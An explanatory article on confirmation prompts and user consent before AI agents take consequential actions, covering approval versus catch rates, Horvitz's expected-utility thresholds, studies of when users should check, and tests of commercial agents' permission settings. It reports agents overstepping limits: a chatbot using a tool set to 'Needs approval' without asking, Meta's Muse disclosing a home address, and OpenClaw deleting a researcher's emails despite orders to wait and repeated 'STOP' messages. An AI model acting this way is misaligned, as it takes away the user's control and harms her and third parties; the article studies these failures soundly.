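# Confirmation Prompts and User Consent Before Consequential Agent Actions

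## What a confirmation prompt does

A confirmation prompt asks the user to approve or deny a specific action before a program carries it out. Desktop software has long used such prompts, mostly before deleting or overwriting something. They matter more with software agents, which are programs built on language models that follow instructions in ordinary words by operating other software. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions, along with active monitoring and refusals of high-risk tasks, among the safeguards for an agent that used a computer through its screen, cursor and keyboard. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file.

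Suppose an office manager tells an agent to send the March budget to Tom at the catering firm. The agent searches her files, finds a spreadsheet with that name, looks up Tom's address and writes a covering note. None of this changes anything outside her account. Before the agent sends anything, the software around the model checks the proposed step against her permission settings. If they require approval, the program pauses and shows her a card with the recipient, the file name and two buttons. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the application receives the name of the tool the model has requested and the input for it, shows the request to the user, and returns "allow" or "deny".

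A confirmation prompt may offer more than yes and no. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a user can approve only the current action, or approve it and allow future low-risk actions through the same account without being asked again. Some personal accounts also have an "always allow" button. One click can therefore authorize many later actions as well as the current one.

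An approved action can still go wrong. A colleague might save a new version of the spreadsheet while the card waits for an answer, so that the manager approves one file and the agent sends another. OpenAI's sample code for browser agents checks an approved click again just before making it, because the page may have changed in the meantime. OpenAI also tells developers to check the saved result before reporting success. Its *Connected apps in ChatGPT* warns that approval alone does not establish that the provider completed a financial transaction.

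### Finding out, checking and authorising

A confirmation prompt can serve three different purposes: finding out what the user wants, catching mistakes, and authorizing the agent to act.

Suppose there are two March budgets, one for the staff party that Tom is catering and one for the whole department. A clarifying question ("the party or the department?") settles which one the manager meant. Anthropic's developer tools handle such questions separately from approval requests and present them as multiple-choice options. Anthropic notes that these questions are especially common while the agent is still planning and has made no changes. A confirmation prompt comes after the agent has already picked a file, and choosing "Deny" tells the agent only that something is wrong, not what the problem is.

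The second job, catching a mistake, depends on what the card contains. If the agent has picked the department's budget, the manager can stop it only if the card lets her tell the two files apart. Cloudscape, a design system for web interfaces, advises designers to include unique identifiers, link directly to the resource where possible, and label the button with the action itself, such as "Delete". This advice would help her here. It would not help if the agent had picked the right file but the card did not mention the file's second sheet, which listed staff salaries, because she could read the whole card and still send them.

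The third job is consent. The agent isn't allowed to send the file until she clicks "Allow", and her click gives it permission whether or not she has read the card. A prompt can therefore obtain consent but fail as a check, as it does when she clicks after a glance and the agent sends the salaries to a caterer.

A user can also check an action correctly without having the authority to approve it. Suppose she opens the attachment, reads it and correctly confirms that it is the file she meant to send, but only the finance director may release budgets to outsiders. Software can enforce some limits on authority. OpenAI notes, for example, that a saved approval in ChatGPT does not override the restrictions of a managed workspace. Software is less help when colleagues whose salaries are in the file have not agreed to share them.

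A user who tells an agent to "send Tom the budget" has arguably already consented to sending it. But the instruction doesn't specify which file, which Tom or what the note says, so the agent chooses these itself. A confirmation prompt before sending is mostly useful as a check on those choices.

An agent may treat a user's instruction as consent even when a product setting appears to require separate approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents and found that the Claude chatbot sometimes used a tool without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft, and the logged request carried a marker that no approval was required. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the logged marker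 is better evidence. A user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked. Creating a draft is a mild case because nobody else receives it, but sending an email based on the same inference would be more serious.

### What makes an action consequential

Confirmation prompts make sense before consequential actions, meaning those that are hard to undo or that affect money, private data or other people. Users don't want to confirm steps like scrolling down a page. Under OpenAI's similar test for its connected apps, an action may need extra review when it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. OpenAI's examples range from posting a comment to making a purchase.

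Actions differ in how easily they can be undone. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) ran workshops with 12 specialists to classify the effects of actions in phone apps. They started with three grades of reversibility and ended with five. Some actions take one step to undo, like switching to dark mode, and others take several. Some can be undone only for a while, such as sending a message that can be retracted within two minutes. For others, the difficulty depends on the stage, as with cancelling an order before or after it ships. The hardest to undo require outside help, such as deleting an account that only customer service can restore. Zhang and colleagues use a separate category for effects that remain after an action is reversed, and this category matters most for the manager. Even if she could recall the email, Tom may already have read it.

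The size of a possible loss is separate from whether it can be reversed. A five-dollar ticket may be non-refundable, and a large hotel booking may be free to cancel until Friday. Some scales combine the two. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a harm scale for grading recorded sessions, on which 0 is a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. This scale is useful for sorting incidents, but a middle score could mean a small permanent loss or a large recoverable one, and these may call for different prompts.

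Zhang and colleagues added effects on other people to their classification only during the workshops. These effects include passing on a contact's details without that person's consent and changing how others see the user. Exposure of private data overlaps with them but also covers the user's own data, as when an app gains access to her location. The distinction matters for consent because the manager can accept a risk to her own data by clicking "Allow", but she cannot accept one on behalf of Tom or her colleagues.

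Zhang and colleagues also asked annotators to rate actions by how involved they would want to be. "Minimal" impact meant that the action could safely run without their confirmation, "moderate" that they would like to confirm it or see a summary first, and "significant" that they would not let it run automatically and would want to step in themselves. The annotators rated 209 recordings by people who had been asked to look for actions that users would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent, and judged 26.8% minimal, 49.3% moderate and 23.9% significant. By these ratings, a confirmation prompt was unnecessary for more than a quarter of the actions and insufficient for nearly another quarter.

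The first two annotators of each action agreed on its overall level 95.0% of the time but on its grade of reversibility only 55.5%. These percentages don't correct for chance agreement, which can be high when one answer is much more common than the others. Still, people seem to find it easier to say whether they want to be asked than to say exactly what makes an action risky, which a designer has to do when writing the criteria in advance.

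### Approval rate and catch rate

A consequential action can be one the user wants. The manager does want to send Tom a budget, and someone presumably asked for most of the payments an agent proposes. This makes it hard to tell from a record of clicks whether prompts help.

Two measures are easy to confuse here. The approval rate is the share of all prompts that people approve, whether they wanted the action or not. The catch rate is the share of dangerous or unwanted actions that a reviewer, human or machine, blocks. Take 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unwanted, and four imaginary reviewers:

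| Reviewer | Requests approved | Wanted actions denied | Unwanted actions denied | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 990 | 0 | 10 | 99% | 100% |
| Careful, a little too strict | 970 | 20 | 10 | 97% | 100% |
| Denies 30 harmless requests | 970 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The two middle reviewers have the same approval rate, but one catches every unwanted action and the other catches none. Someone who denied 30 requests at random would also approve 97%, and would catch an average of 0.3 of the 10 unwanted actions, or 3%. The faultless reviewer approves more requests than the careful one.

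In general, let *p* be the share of requests that are unwanted, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of wanted actions that the reviewer denies by mistake. Then

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

When *p* is 1%, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% changes the approval rate by only one percentage point, and a slight change in *f* can hide that difference completely. The 97% figure is the approval rate Anthropic reports for permission prompts in Claude Code. On its own, it is consistent with both careful review and no review at all.

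A high approval rate is a sign of poor review if unwanted requests are common. If 60 of the 1,000 requests were unwanted and the reviewer denied only 30, the reviewer caught at most half of them. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which requests were unwanted, so evaluators usually plant them. Evaluators also need to measure how often the reviewer denies legitimate requests, because a reviewer who denies everything catches every unwanted request but stops the agent from doing anything.

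### The dispute between Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated how much to leave to software agents at two conferences. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), published in the magazine *interactions*, contains excerpts. In it, Shneiderman defends "direct manipulation", his 1982 term for software in which people point at things on the screen, act in small reversible steps and see the result at once. Such software has little need of confirmation prompts, because users make each change themselves, can see it and can undo it. Shneiderman's central concern is responsibility. He argues that people who understand and control what the machine does are willing to answer for it, and that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" undermines this.

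Maes replied that people already had more to keep track of than they could handle, so they had to delegate. Her group had built Kasbah, a marketplace in which agents traded second-hand goods for their owners. A seller might tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and take up to two months to sell it. The agent then haggled by itself within those limits. Maes thought users still had to understand what the agent did and should "never feel out of control". She agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but she didn't think this raised any problem that was unique to agents.

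Maes and Shneiderman were closer by the end of their debate than its billing suggests. Maes described agents as a complement to direct manipulation, and Shneiderman accepted clever automation "below the table" so long as the part the user sees stays predictable. Maes also narrowed her case when asked about medical systems and cockpits. She said that she worked on applications where an error does little harm, such as an agent that suggests the wrong web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Present-day agents make purchases and delete files, which is well outside that limit. A confirmation prompt is an attempt to combine the two positions. The agent does the work, as Maes wanted, and the person makes the final decision before anything serious happens, as Shneiderman might have insisted.

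*Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining direct control and automation in mixed-initiative systems, where either the person or the software may take the next step. This approach leaves open when the software should stop and ask.

One approach, which Horvitz worked out, is to ask the user only when the answer is worth the interruption. A stricter one is to ask before every consequential action. Microsoft, for example, tells developers who extend its Copilot assistant to keep the prompt, with no "always allow" option, for any action with side effects in an external system. A third approach is to ask rarely and set standing rules beforehand, under which each kind of action is allowed, forbidden or requires confirmation. Kasbah's price floor was an early, similar limit. The most recent approach is to have a reviewing model, a second AI model, allow or block the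 agent's actions in place of a human approver, and to involve the user only when it objects.

Which of these looks best depends on three questions. The first is whether people keep paying attention to repeated prompts. If they don't, asking more often yields more consent and less checking. The second is whether an attentive person can judge an action from what the prompt shows. The manager couldn't, because the card left out the salary sheet. The third is whether approving an action makes a person responsible for the result, since the manager will be recorded as having approved sending Tom salaries she never saw.

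## Ask when the answer is worth the interruption

Asking about every action wastes the user's time, but if the agent never asks, she is left to discover its mistakes herself. An early compromise was to ask only when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption. This requires estimating how likely the user is to want the action, and someone has to decide how high that estimate must be before the agent acts without asking.

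### Thresholds for suggesting and acting

Maes's group had built agents along these lines several years before her debate with Shneiderman. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described an email agent and a calendar agent that learned by watching their users. Each time the user did something, such as filing a message, the agent stored the situation and the action. When a new message or invitation arrived, the agent found the few most similar stored situations and predicted an action from what the user had done in them. It also computed a confidence level, which was high when the user had taken the same action in the closest matches, and low when those actions conflicted or the agent had stored few situations.

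The agent compared its confidence with two thresholds. Below the "tell-me" threshold, it showed its guess only if the user asked. Between the two, it offered the action as a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and listed the action in a report for the user to inspect later. Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and Maes and Kozierok suggested higher "do-it" thresholds for actions that are harder to reverse. For example, a user might let the agent file newsletters when it was fairly confident, but require near-certainty before it declined an invitation. Kozierok and Maes (1992) added in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* that a user might let the agent respond on its own only when the meeting was at least a certain time away, which would also leave time to fix a mistake.

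Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of simulated invitations. The agents learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected the agents to learn more slowly from real people, who are less consistent than simulated ones. According to Schiaffino (2006), the most common approach among such agents was to use these two thresholds to choose between acting, suggesting and doing nothing.

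Users still had to choose the method's thresholds. They could look at a graph of the agent's past predictions and pick levels that separated most of the right predictions from the wrong ones. But the graph showed only how often the agent was wrong, and a user also needs to consider how serious each mistake would be.

### LookOut and the expected-utility rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how to calculate such thresholds from how good or bad each outcome would be. Its example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something or see their calendar. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment with its best guess at the date and time.

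To estimate the probability, Horvitz trained a text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not. The classifier learned which patterns of wording distinguished the two groups and assigned a probability to each new message. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut also stored that message as a relevant example for later training.

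Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, and let *u* be the value of an outcome to her. Then

EU(act) = *p* · *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(act, unwanted)

EU(ask) = *p* · *u*(ask, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(ask, unwanted)

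EU(do nothing) = *p* · *u*(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(nothing, unwanted).

Plotted against *p*, each of these is a straight line. Asking before an unwanted action is usually better than carrying it out, so the line for asking starts above the line for acting. Asking before a wanted action is usually a little worse than just doing it, so the line for acting ends higher. Doing nothing is best when the user is very unlikely to want the action. The two thresholds are the points where the best option changes.

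Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose that a wanted action is worth 10 to the user, an unwanted one is worth −40, an interruption costs 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks, the user answers correctly. She therefore gets 10 − 2 = 8 when she wants the action and −2 when she doesn't. The formulas become

EU(act) = 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40

EU(ask) = 8*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 2

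EU(do nothing) = 0.

Asking beats doing nothing when 10*p* − 2 > 0, which means *p* is above 0.20. Acting beats asking when 50*p* − 40 > 10*p* − 2, which means *p* is above 0.95. The agent should therefore ask when *p* is between 0.20 and 0.95.

Now suppose the user can undo the unwanted action, so that it is worth −5 instead of −40. The expected utility of acting becomes 15*p* − 5, and the upper threshold falls to 0.60. The lower threshold stays at 0.20.

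| Probability that the action is wanted | Act (loss of 40) | Act (undo for 5) | Ask | Do nothing | Best option, loss of 40 | Best option, undo for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −35 | −3.5 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | −15 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.90 | 5 | 8.5 | 7 | 0 | Ask | Act |
| 0.98 | 9 | 9.7 | 7.8 | 0 | Act | Act |

The same steps work for any numbers. Call the benefit of a wanted action *B*, the loss from an unwanted one *L* and the harm from an interruption *c*. Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *c*/*B*. Acting is better than asking when the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − *p*) × *L*, is less than *c*, which means *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*. The choice between acting and asking doesn't depend on *B*, because a user who wants the action gets its benefit either way. The importance of a task therefore doesn't justify skipping the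 question, unless the delay would reduce the benefit.

If the penalty for interrupting is high enough, asking is never the best option. In the example with a loss of 40, this happens once the penalty exceeds 8, because the two thresholds meet at 0.80. The agent should then act above 0.80 and do nothing below it.

LookOut's mistakes were mild. At worst it opened an unwanted calendar, and the user could correct or discard the proposed appointment before saving it. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the most relevant week. Horvitz recommended that uncertain software do less but do it correctly. An agent that isn't sure about an email can similarly leave it as a draft, so that a wrong guess does less harm.

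The calculation also depends on the user answering correctly. If she approves unwanted actions without reading the prompt, it interrupts her but gives her little protection.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to agents built on language models, which compared the expected gain from a question with the effort of answering it. They criticized fixed confidence thresholds because these need adjusting for each task and because some methods ignore the stakes. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, by as much as 1.36 points on their utility scale when the penalty for asking was high. The questions were mostly about what the user wanted rather than requests for permission, but the calculation is the same. In the worked example, at *p* = 0.90, acting without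 asking is worth 5. A correct answer would raise that to 9, before subtracting 2 for the interruption. The answer is worth 4, so the agent should ask. At *p* = 0.98, the answer is worth only 0.8, so the agent shouldn't ask.

### What an interruption costs

The value of *c* depends on what the user is doing. Horvitz found that LookOut's users wanted time to read a message before they accepted help with it, and more time for longer messages, up to a point. LookOut therefore delayed its offers according to the length of the message. It also withdrew a question if the user didn't answer after a while, and waited longer when it estimated that she was more likely to want help.

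Horvitz and his colleagues went on to put prices on interruptions. For *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) filmed people at work over their shoulders and recorded what they did on their computers. The participants then watched the video and labelled each stretch of time as having a low, medium or high cost of interruption. They also stated how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption, such as a phone call or an alert on the screen, in each of these states. From this, software could learn to estimate the user's state from her current activity and compute

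expected cost of interruption = Σ (probability of each state × cost of the interruption in that state).

An agent can compare an interruption with other losses by putting a dollar value on it. Suppose a user would pay $1 to avoid being asked a question now, and the agent is 95% sure she wants a non-refundable ticket. If the ticket costs $12, the expected loss from buying it without asking is 60 cents, so the agent should buy it. If it costs $40, the expected loss is $2, so the agent should ask.

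Calendars help show whether someone is busy, but people sometimes skip meetings. *Coordinates*, which Horvitz and colleagues first presented in 2002, describes a system that estimated the probability that the user would attend a meeting. It then estimated how disruptive an interruption would be by averaging a value for that meeting and a default value for the time of day, weighted by the probabilities that the user would attend or skip the meeting.

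Horvitz, Koch and Apacible's *BusyBody* (2004) replaced the video sessions with a pop-up that asked users at intervals whether they were busy. The program learned to predict their answers from signs such as how often they switched windows and whether they were talking. After several weeks with four Microsoft employees, it predicted answers it had not been trained on with 70% to 87% accuracy. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each person was busy, because always guessing "busy" would be 85% accurate for someone who is busy 85% of the time. The pop-ups were also interruptions themselves, and participants found them somewhat annoying. Kapoor (2008) dealt with this by weighing the disruption from each question against how much the answer would improve later predictions.

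*Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of research on mobile alerts, reports that some users don't mind interruptions at work that others find very disruptive. An agent that relied on an average estimate of disruption would ask some users too often and others too rarely.

A confirmation prompt takes time because the user has to read and judge the request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how long people took to approve or deny an agent's actions. The median was 16.3 seconds with a short description of the action, and 38.6 seconds when the prompt also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of events. People approved fewer unsafe actions with the fuller prompt. The amount of information in a prompt can therefore affect both how long the interruption lasts and how useful the answer is.

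### When to check a long task

LookOut made one decision at a time, but an agent that fills a shopping cart may take many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when such an agent should stop and ask the user to confirm its progress. They presented their paper, *When Should Users Check?*, at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction.

In an initial study, eight people supervised commercial agents on tasks such as planning a trip and editing a picture. Seven disliked checking the result only at the end. When the final result was wrong, most participants went through the steps from the beginning to find the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from that point.

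Zhou and colleagues modeled how much time this routine takes. In their model, each step has some probability of being correct, and after one wrong step, everything that follows is also wrong until the user corrects it. If each step is 91% reliable, four steps in a row have a 69% chance of being free of errors, but 12 have only a 32% chance. Frequent checks mean more time spent on confirmations, but they leave the user fewer steps to search and the agent fewer to redo when something goes wrong.

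For each possible position of the next check, the model adds the time needed to confirm the work, the expected time for finding and repairing an error, and the expected time for the rest of the task. It works backwards from the final step, where there is always a check, to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time. The probabilities and times can differ from step to step, so a check comes sooner when a step is unreliable.

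To test the model, Zhou and colleagues asked 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent on an eight-step shopping task, a 12-step image-editing task and a 16-step cooking game. Participants did each task twice, once checking the agent's work on the model's schedule and once checking only at the end. The two versions of a task had different content but an error planted at the same point. Zhou and colleagues fixed the agent's speed and reliability in advance, so neither could explain a difference between the schedules.

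The model's schedule reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Participants spent more time confirming but less time searching for errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work. Each confirmation was 38% quicker on average because there were fewer steps to consider.

| Runs compared | Change in time with the model's schedule |
|---|---|
| Shopping | −17.44% |
| Image editing | −7.46% |
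| Cooking game | −15.64% |
| Early error (all tasks) | about −29% |
| Error in the middle (image editing and cooking) | about −2% |
| Late error (all tasks) | +4.5% |

Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the model's schedule, seven preferred to check only at the end, and two had no preference. Participants tended to want fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as shopping, although agents often failed at them. A schedule based on real error rates can therefore seem excessive to users.

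The size of the saving depends heavily on the study's design. Both runs in each comparison contained an error, and when a run has no error, an extra check only takes time. At the error rates Zhou and colleagues used, roughly a third of runs would be error-free, and with more reliable agents, many more would be. They simulated other checking schedules but didn't ask participants to try checking after every step. The study therefore supports some intermediate checking over none when agents make frequent mistakes, especially early in a task.

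The study by Zhou and colleagues provides less guidance on consequential actions. In the experiment, users checked steps the agent had already taken, and every error could be fixed by redoing the work. Checking afterward is fine for a shopping cart but too late for a payment or an email. The model also accounted only for time, and Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money, emotional burden and risk in future versions.

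### When the estimates are wrong

An agent needs at least a rough idea of *p* and *L* to apply Horvitz's rule, and both are hard to estimate. LookOut only had to recognize a single goal in one kind of text. A general-purpose agent might have to estimate, within a minute, how likely its user is to want a file deleted and how much losing it would harm her. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a benchmark that avoids this difficulty by turning each task into an optimization problem. A solver can then calculate exactly how much worse a plan could become if the agent failed to ask about a particular fact. This is a good way to test whether agents ask useful questions, but an agent working in a manager's inbox has no solver to make that calculation.

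Designers can make do with coarse categories of loss. With an interruption that costs 2, as before, the upper threshold would be:

| Possible loss | Example | Act without asking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Filing a message in the wrong folder | 0.60 |
| 40 | Booking the wrong non-refundable ticket | 0.95 |
| 400 | Sending a confidential file to a client | 0.995 |
| 4,000 | Permanently deleting a company's records | 0.9995 |

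A designer who can't tell whether a loss is 400 or 800 would still put the threshold above 99%. The phone-action ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can make such coarse judgments. Horvitz also let users set LookOut's thresholds directly, without assigning a value to any outcome, though a user who does this still implicitly judges how bad a mistake would be.

The categories don't solve the problem of an overconfident agent. Suppose an agent puts *p* at 0.98 when the true figure is 0.85. In the original example, where a mistake means a loss of 40, the agent acts. The true expected utility of acting is 2.5, while asking would have been worth 6.5. If the user can undo the action, so that a mistake means a loss of only 5, acting is worth 7.75 and is still the better choice. Overconfidence therefore matters most for actions that are hard to undo, where users most need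 protection.

*Just Do It!?* (Abu-Ghazaleh, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) used 90 tasks to test agents that operate a computer through its screen. Some were ambiguous, some had contradictory or impossible goals, and some required attention to context. The agents consistently showed "blind goal-directedness", the paper's term for a bias towards pursuing a goal whether or not it is safe or feasible. An agent with this bias is a poor judge of when it needs to ask, because the assumption that leads it to the wrong action can also make it confident.

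Estimates can improve with experience. In Maes and Kozierok's system, a user could look through the report of automatic actions and tell the agent not to repeat one, and the agent stored the right action as a new example. Zhou and colleagues propose that the agent start with an assumed number of successes and failures, add each new result, and use the share of successes as its estimate. An agent that starts with nine successes and one failure would estimate *p* at 0.90, and ten more successes would raise this to 0.95.

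At that rate, the agent would need 1,990 successes in a row to reach 0.9995. Learning from corrections can therefore reduce prompts for filing messages, which happens every day, but it can't justify deleting a company's records without asking. The count may also be too high, because an agent that acts without asking can record a success when the user hasn't noticed a mistake. Asking gives the agent the user's actual judgment, as long as she thinks about the question before answering.

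### A right to be asked

Even if an agent's estimates were perfect, people could object that correctly predicting their consent isn't the same as obtaining it. Suppose an agent knows there is a 99.99% chance that the office manager would approve sending a budget to Tom. Under the rule, it should usually send the file without asking, but she could still complain that the decision was hers.

One reply is to include this in the calculation. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a general framework in which Horvitz's rule is one case, allows for answers that change what an agent is authorized to do as well as what it believes. More simply, let *W* be the value that the manager places on being asked, whatever her answer would have been. Acting without asking then loses *W* every time, and asking is better than acting when

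(1 − *p*) × *L* + *W* > *c*.

If *W* is greater than the burden of an interruption, the agent asks no matter how confident it is. This describes a preference reasonably well, such as wanting to see every email before it goes out, but it describes a right less well. The burden of interrupting the manager rises when she is busy and would at some point exceed *W*, so the agent could make her decisions for her because she was in a meeting. Most people who claim a right to decide something don't think they lose it when they are hard to reach.

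Horvitz's rule also compares only the value to the user of acting and not acting, so harm to the colleagues whose salaries are in the budget is left out unless a designer adds it. Even then, a large enough benefit to the manager could outweigh a harm that she has no right to accept on their behalf.

A more convincing reply is to make fixed exceptions. The agent always asks before certain actions, whatever its estimate of *p* and however busy the user is, and uses expected utility for everything else. Maes and Kozierok mention that their learning agents could also follow hard-and-fast rules, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. Exceptions also help with the estimation problem, because a designer doesn't need to know whether an agent is 99.9% or 99.99% reliable if it has to ask either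 way.

Exceptions bring back some of the interruptions that the rule was meant to avoid. An agent that must always ask before making a payment will ask about the fiftieth identical invoice as well as the first. Whether the exceptions are worth the extra interruptions depends on how many kinds of action they cover. If they cover every consequential action, the agent will weigh expected utility only for minor ones.

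## Ask before every consequential action

Under mandatory approval, the agent asks before every consequential action, no matter how sure it is that the user would agree. Defenders accept that most of these questions will turn out to be unnecessary, but they think the few that matter justify asking every time.

### The case for mandatory approval

An agent can search the office manager's files and messages, but she knows a good deal that isn't in them. She may have heard over lunch that Tom is leaving the catering firm, or that the finance director plans to cut the budget this afternoon. She had no reason to mention either when she gave the instruction. Seeing Tom's name on a confirmation card just before the file goes out may remind her.

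Some losses are also permanent. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 report in *The Guardian* that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which led a buyer to go to his house. Even if Meta fixed the agent afterwards, the buyer would still know the address.

Mandatory approval also guards against overconfidence, because the agent has to ask however confident it is. Failing to ask can lead to the whole loss from a mistake, compared with at most one interruption from an unnecessary question.

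This argument still needs a user who catches some of the mistakes. Let *k* be her catch rate, and suppose she approves everything she wants. The earlier condition under which asking is better than acting then becomes

(1 − *p*) × *k* × *L* > *c*.

If an interruption does 2 units of harm and an unwanted action does 400, a user who catches every mistake benefits from being asked when more than 1 action in 200 is unwanted. That threshold rises to 1 in 100 if she catches half of the mistakes, and to 1 in 20 if she catches a tenth. If an unwanted action does 4,000 units of harm, the threshold is 1 in 200 even for a user who catches only a tenth. Inattention therefore weakens the case for asking, but much less when the potential harm is very large.

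The argument from authority is that the manager, or her employer, has the right to decide what happens to the money, messages and files in her account. This argument doesn't depend on the catch rate. A human assistant who signed her name to a contract couldn't defend himself by proving that she would have signed it.

### What commercial agents ask about

As written, OpenAI's criteria for extra review and Microsoft's rule for Copilot developers come fairly close to mandatory approval. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five Anthropic and OpenAI agents to find out what users get in practice. They connected the chatbots to a Gmail account created for the experiment, gave the desktop agents a folder of files, and set tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each permission setting, then withdrew the permission and checked whether the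 agent could still act.

| Agent | When the user had to approve | What the user could change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action covered by a permission | No way to turn approval off or give it in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (works in a remote browser) | Never | No permission settings for the browser |
| Claude chatbot | By default, though a model sometimes seemed to decide instead | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission |
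| Claude Cowork (works on files on the user's computer) | Before gaining access, for example to delete files in a folder | No way to withdraw access from a session once granted |
| Codex (OpenAI's programming agent) | By default | Review by a model instead, off by default, for the whole session |

In the test, ChatGPT always required approval in chat mode, including to open Gmail, but it opened Gmail without asking in agent mode. OpenAI's help page describes an "always allow" button in chat for some personal accounts, so that option may depend on the account, or OpenAI may have added it after the test.

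Cowork asked for permission first but made it hard to revoke. A new session started without the old permissions, but if the user reopened an earlier session, the agent could still read or delete the same files. The only lasting remedies Michael and Roesner found were the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

Users of programming agents have more ways to avoid prompts. Claude Code, which was not among the five, has a "bypassPermissions" mode that removes the prompts and any automatic reviewer. It also has an automatic mode in which a model reviews actions, and Anthropic made this mode the default in 2026.

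Michael and Roesner concluded that commercial agents often force users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely see or control. Products change quickly, and the test covered only a few tasks in each. Still, the test showed that a company can require approval for an action in one part of a product but not in another.

### The inbox deletion of February 2026

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of an agent that she had told to wait for her approval. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's accounts and lets it run commands on a computer. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue's post about the incident had close to 10 million views and that the incident came up on the main stage of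 the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona.

Yue had used the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She had also deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She then ran the agent on her real inbox. Her post paraphrases her instruction as "confirm before acting". In a reply reproduced by Willison (2026), she explained that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and had added "don't action until I tell you to".

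Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to clear the inbox. One, labelled a "nuclear option", was meant to trash everything from before 15 February except messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm, she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes.

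The OpenClaw agent later told the researcher that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Archived emails still exist, and mail services usually keep trashed ones for a while, so the loss may have been less permanent than the headlines suggested.

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the software around the model replaces earlier text with a shorter version. Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger this and that her instruction disappeared during compaction. She also thought she might have missed a "be proactive" instruction, and said she hadn't figured that part out.

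The agent's explanation doesn't quite fit hers. When she asked afterwards whether it remembered being told to wait, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is poor evidence against her account, because her question had just repeated the instruction, and a language model can produce a fluent apology whether or not the original instruction was still available to it when it acted.

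All the news reports, including the short account by Krebs on Security (2026), rely on Yue's posts and screenshots. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* acknowledged that the whole story might be made up. It would be an odd story for a safety researcher to invent, though, since she had to admit to a "rookie mistake".

### Instructed and enforced confirmation

Yue's messages didn't make OpenClaw hold back any commands, whether the model lost her instruction or didn't follow it. Her instruction was part of the conversation text. At each step, the model generated its next command from the text it had at that point, and OpenClaw ran it. The agent would wait for her only if the instruction was still in that text and the model followed it.

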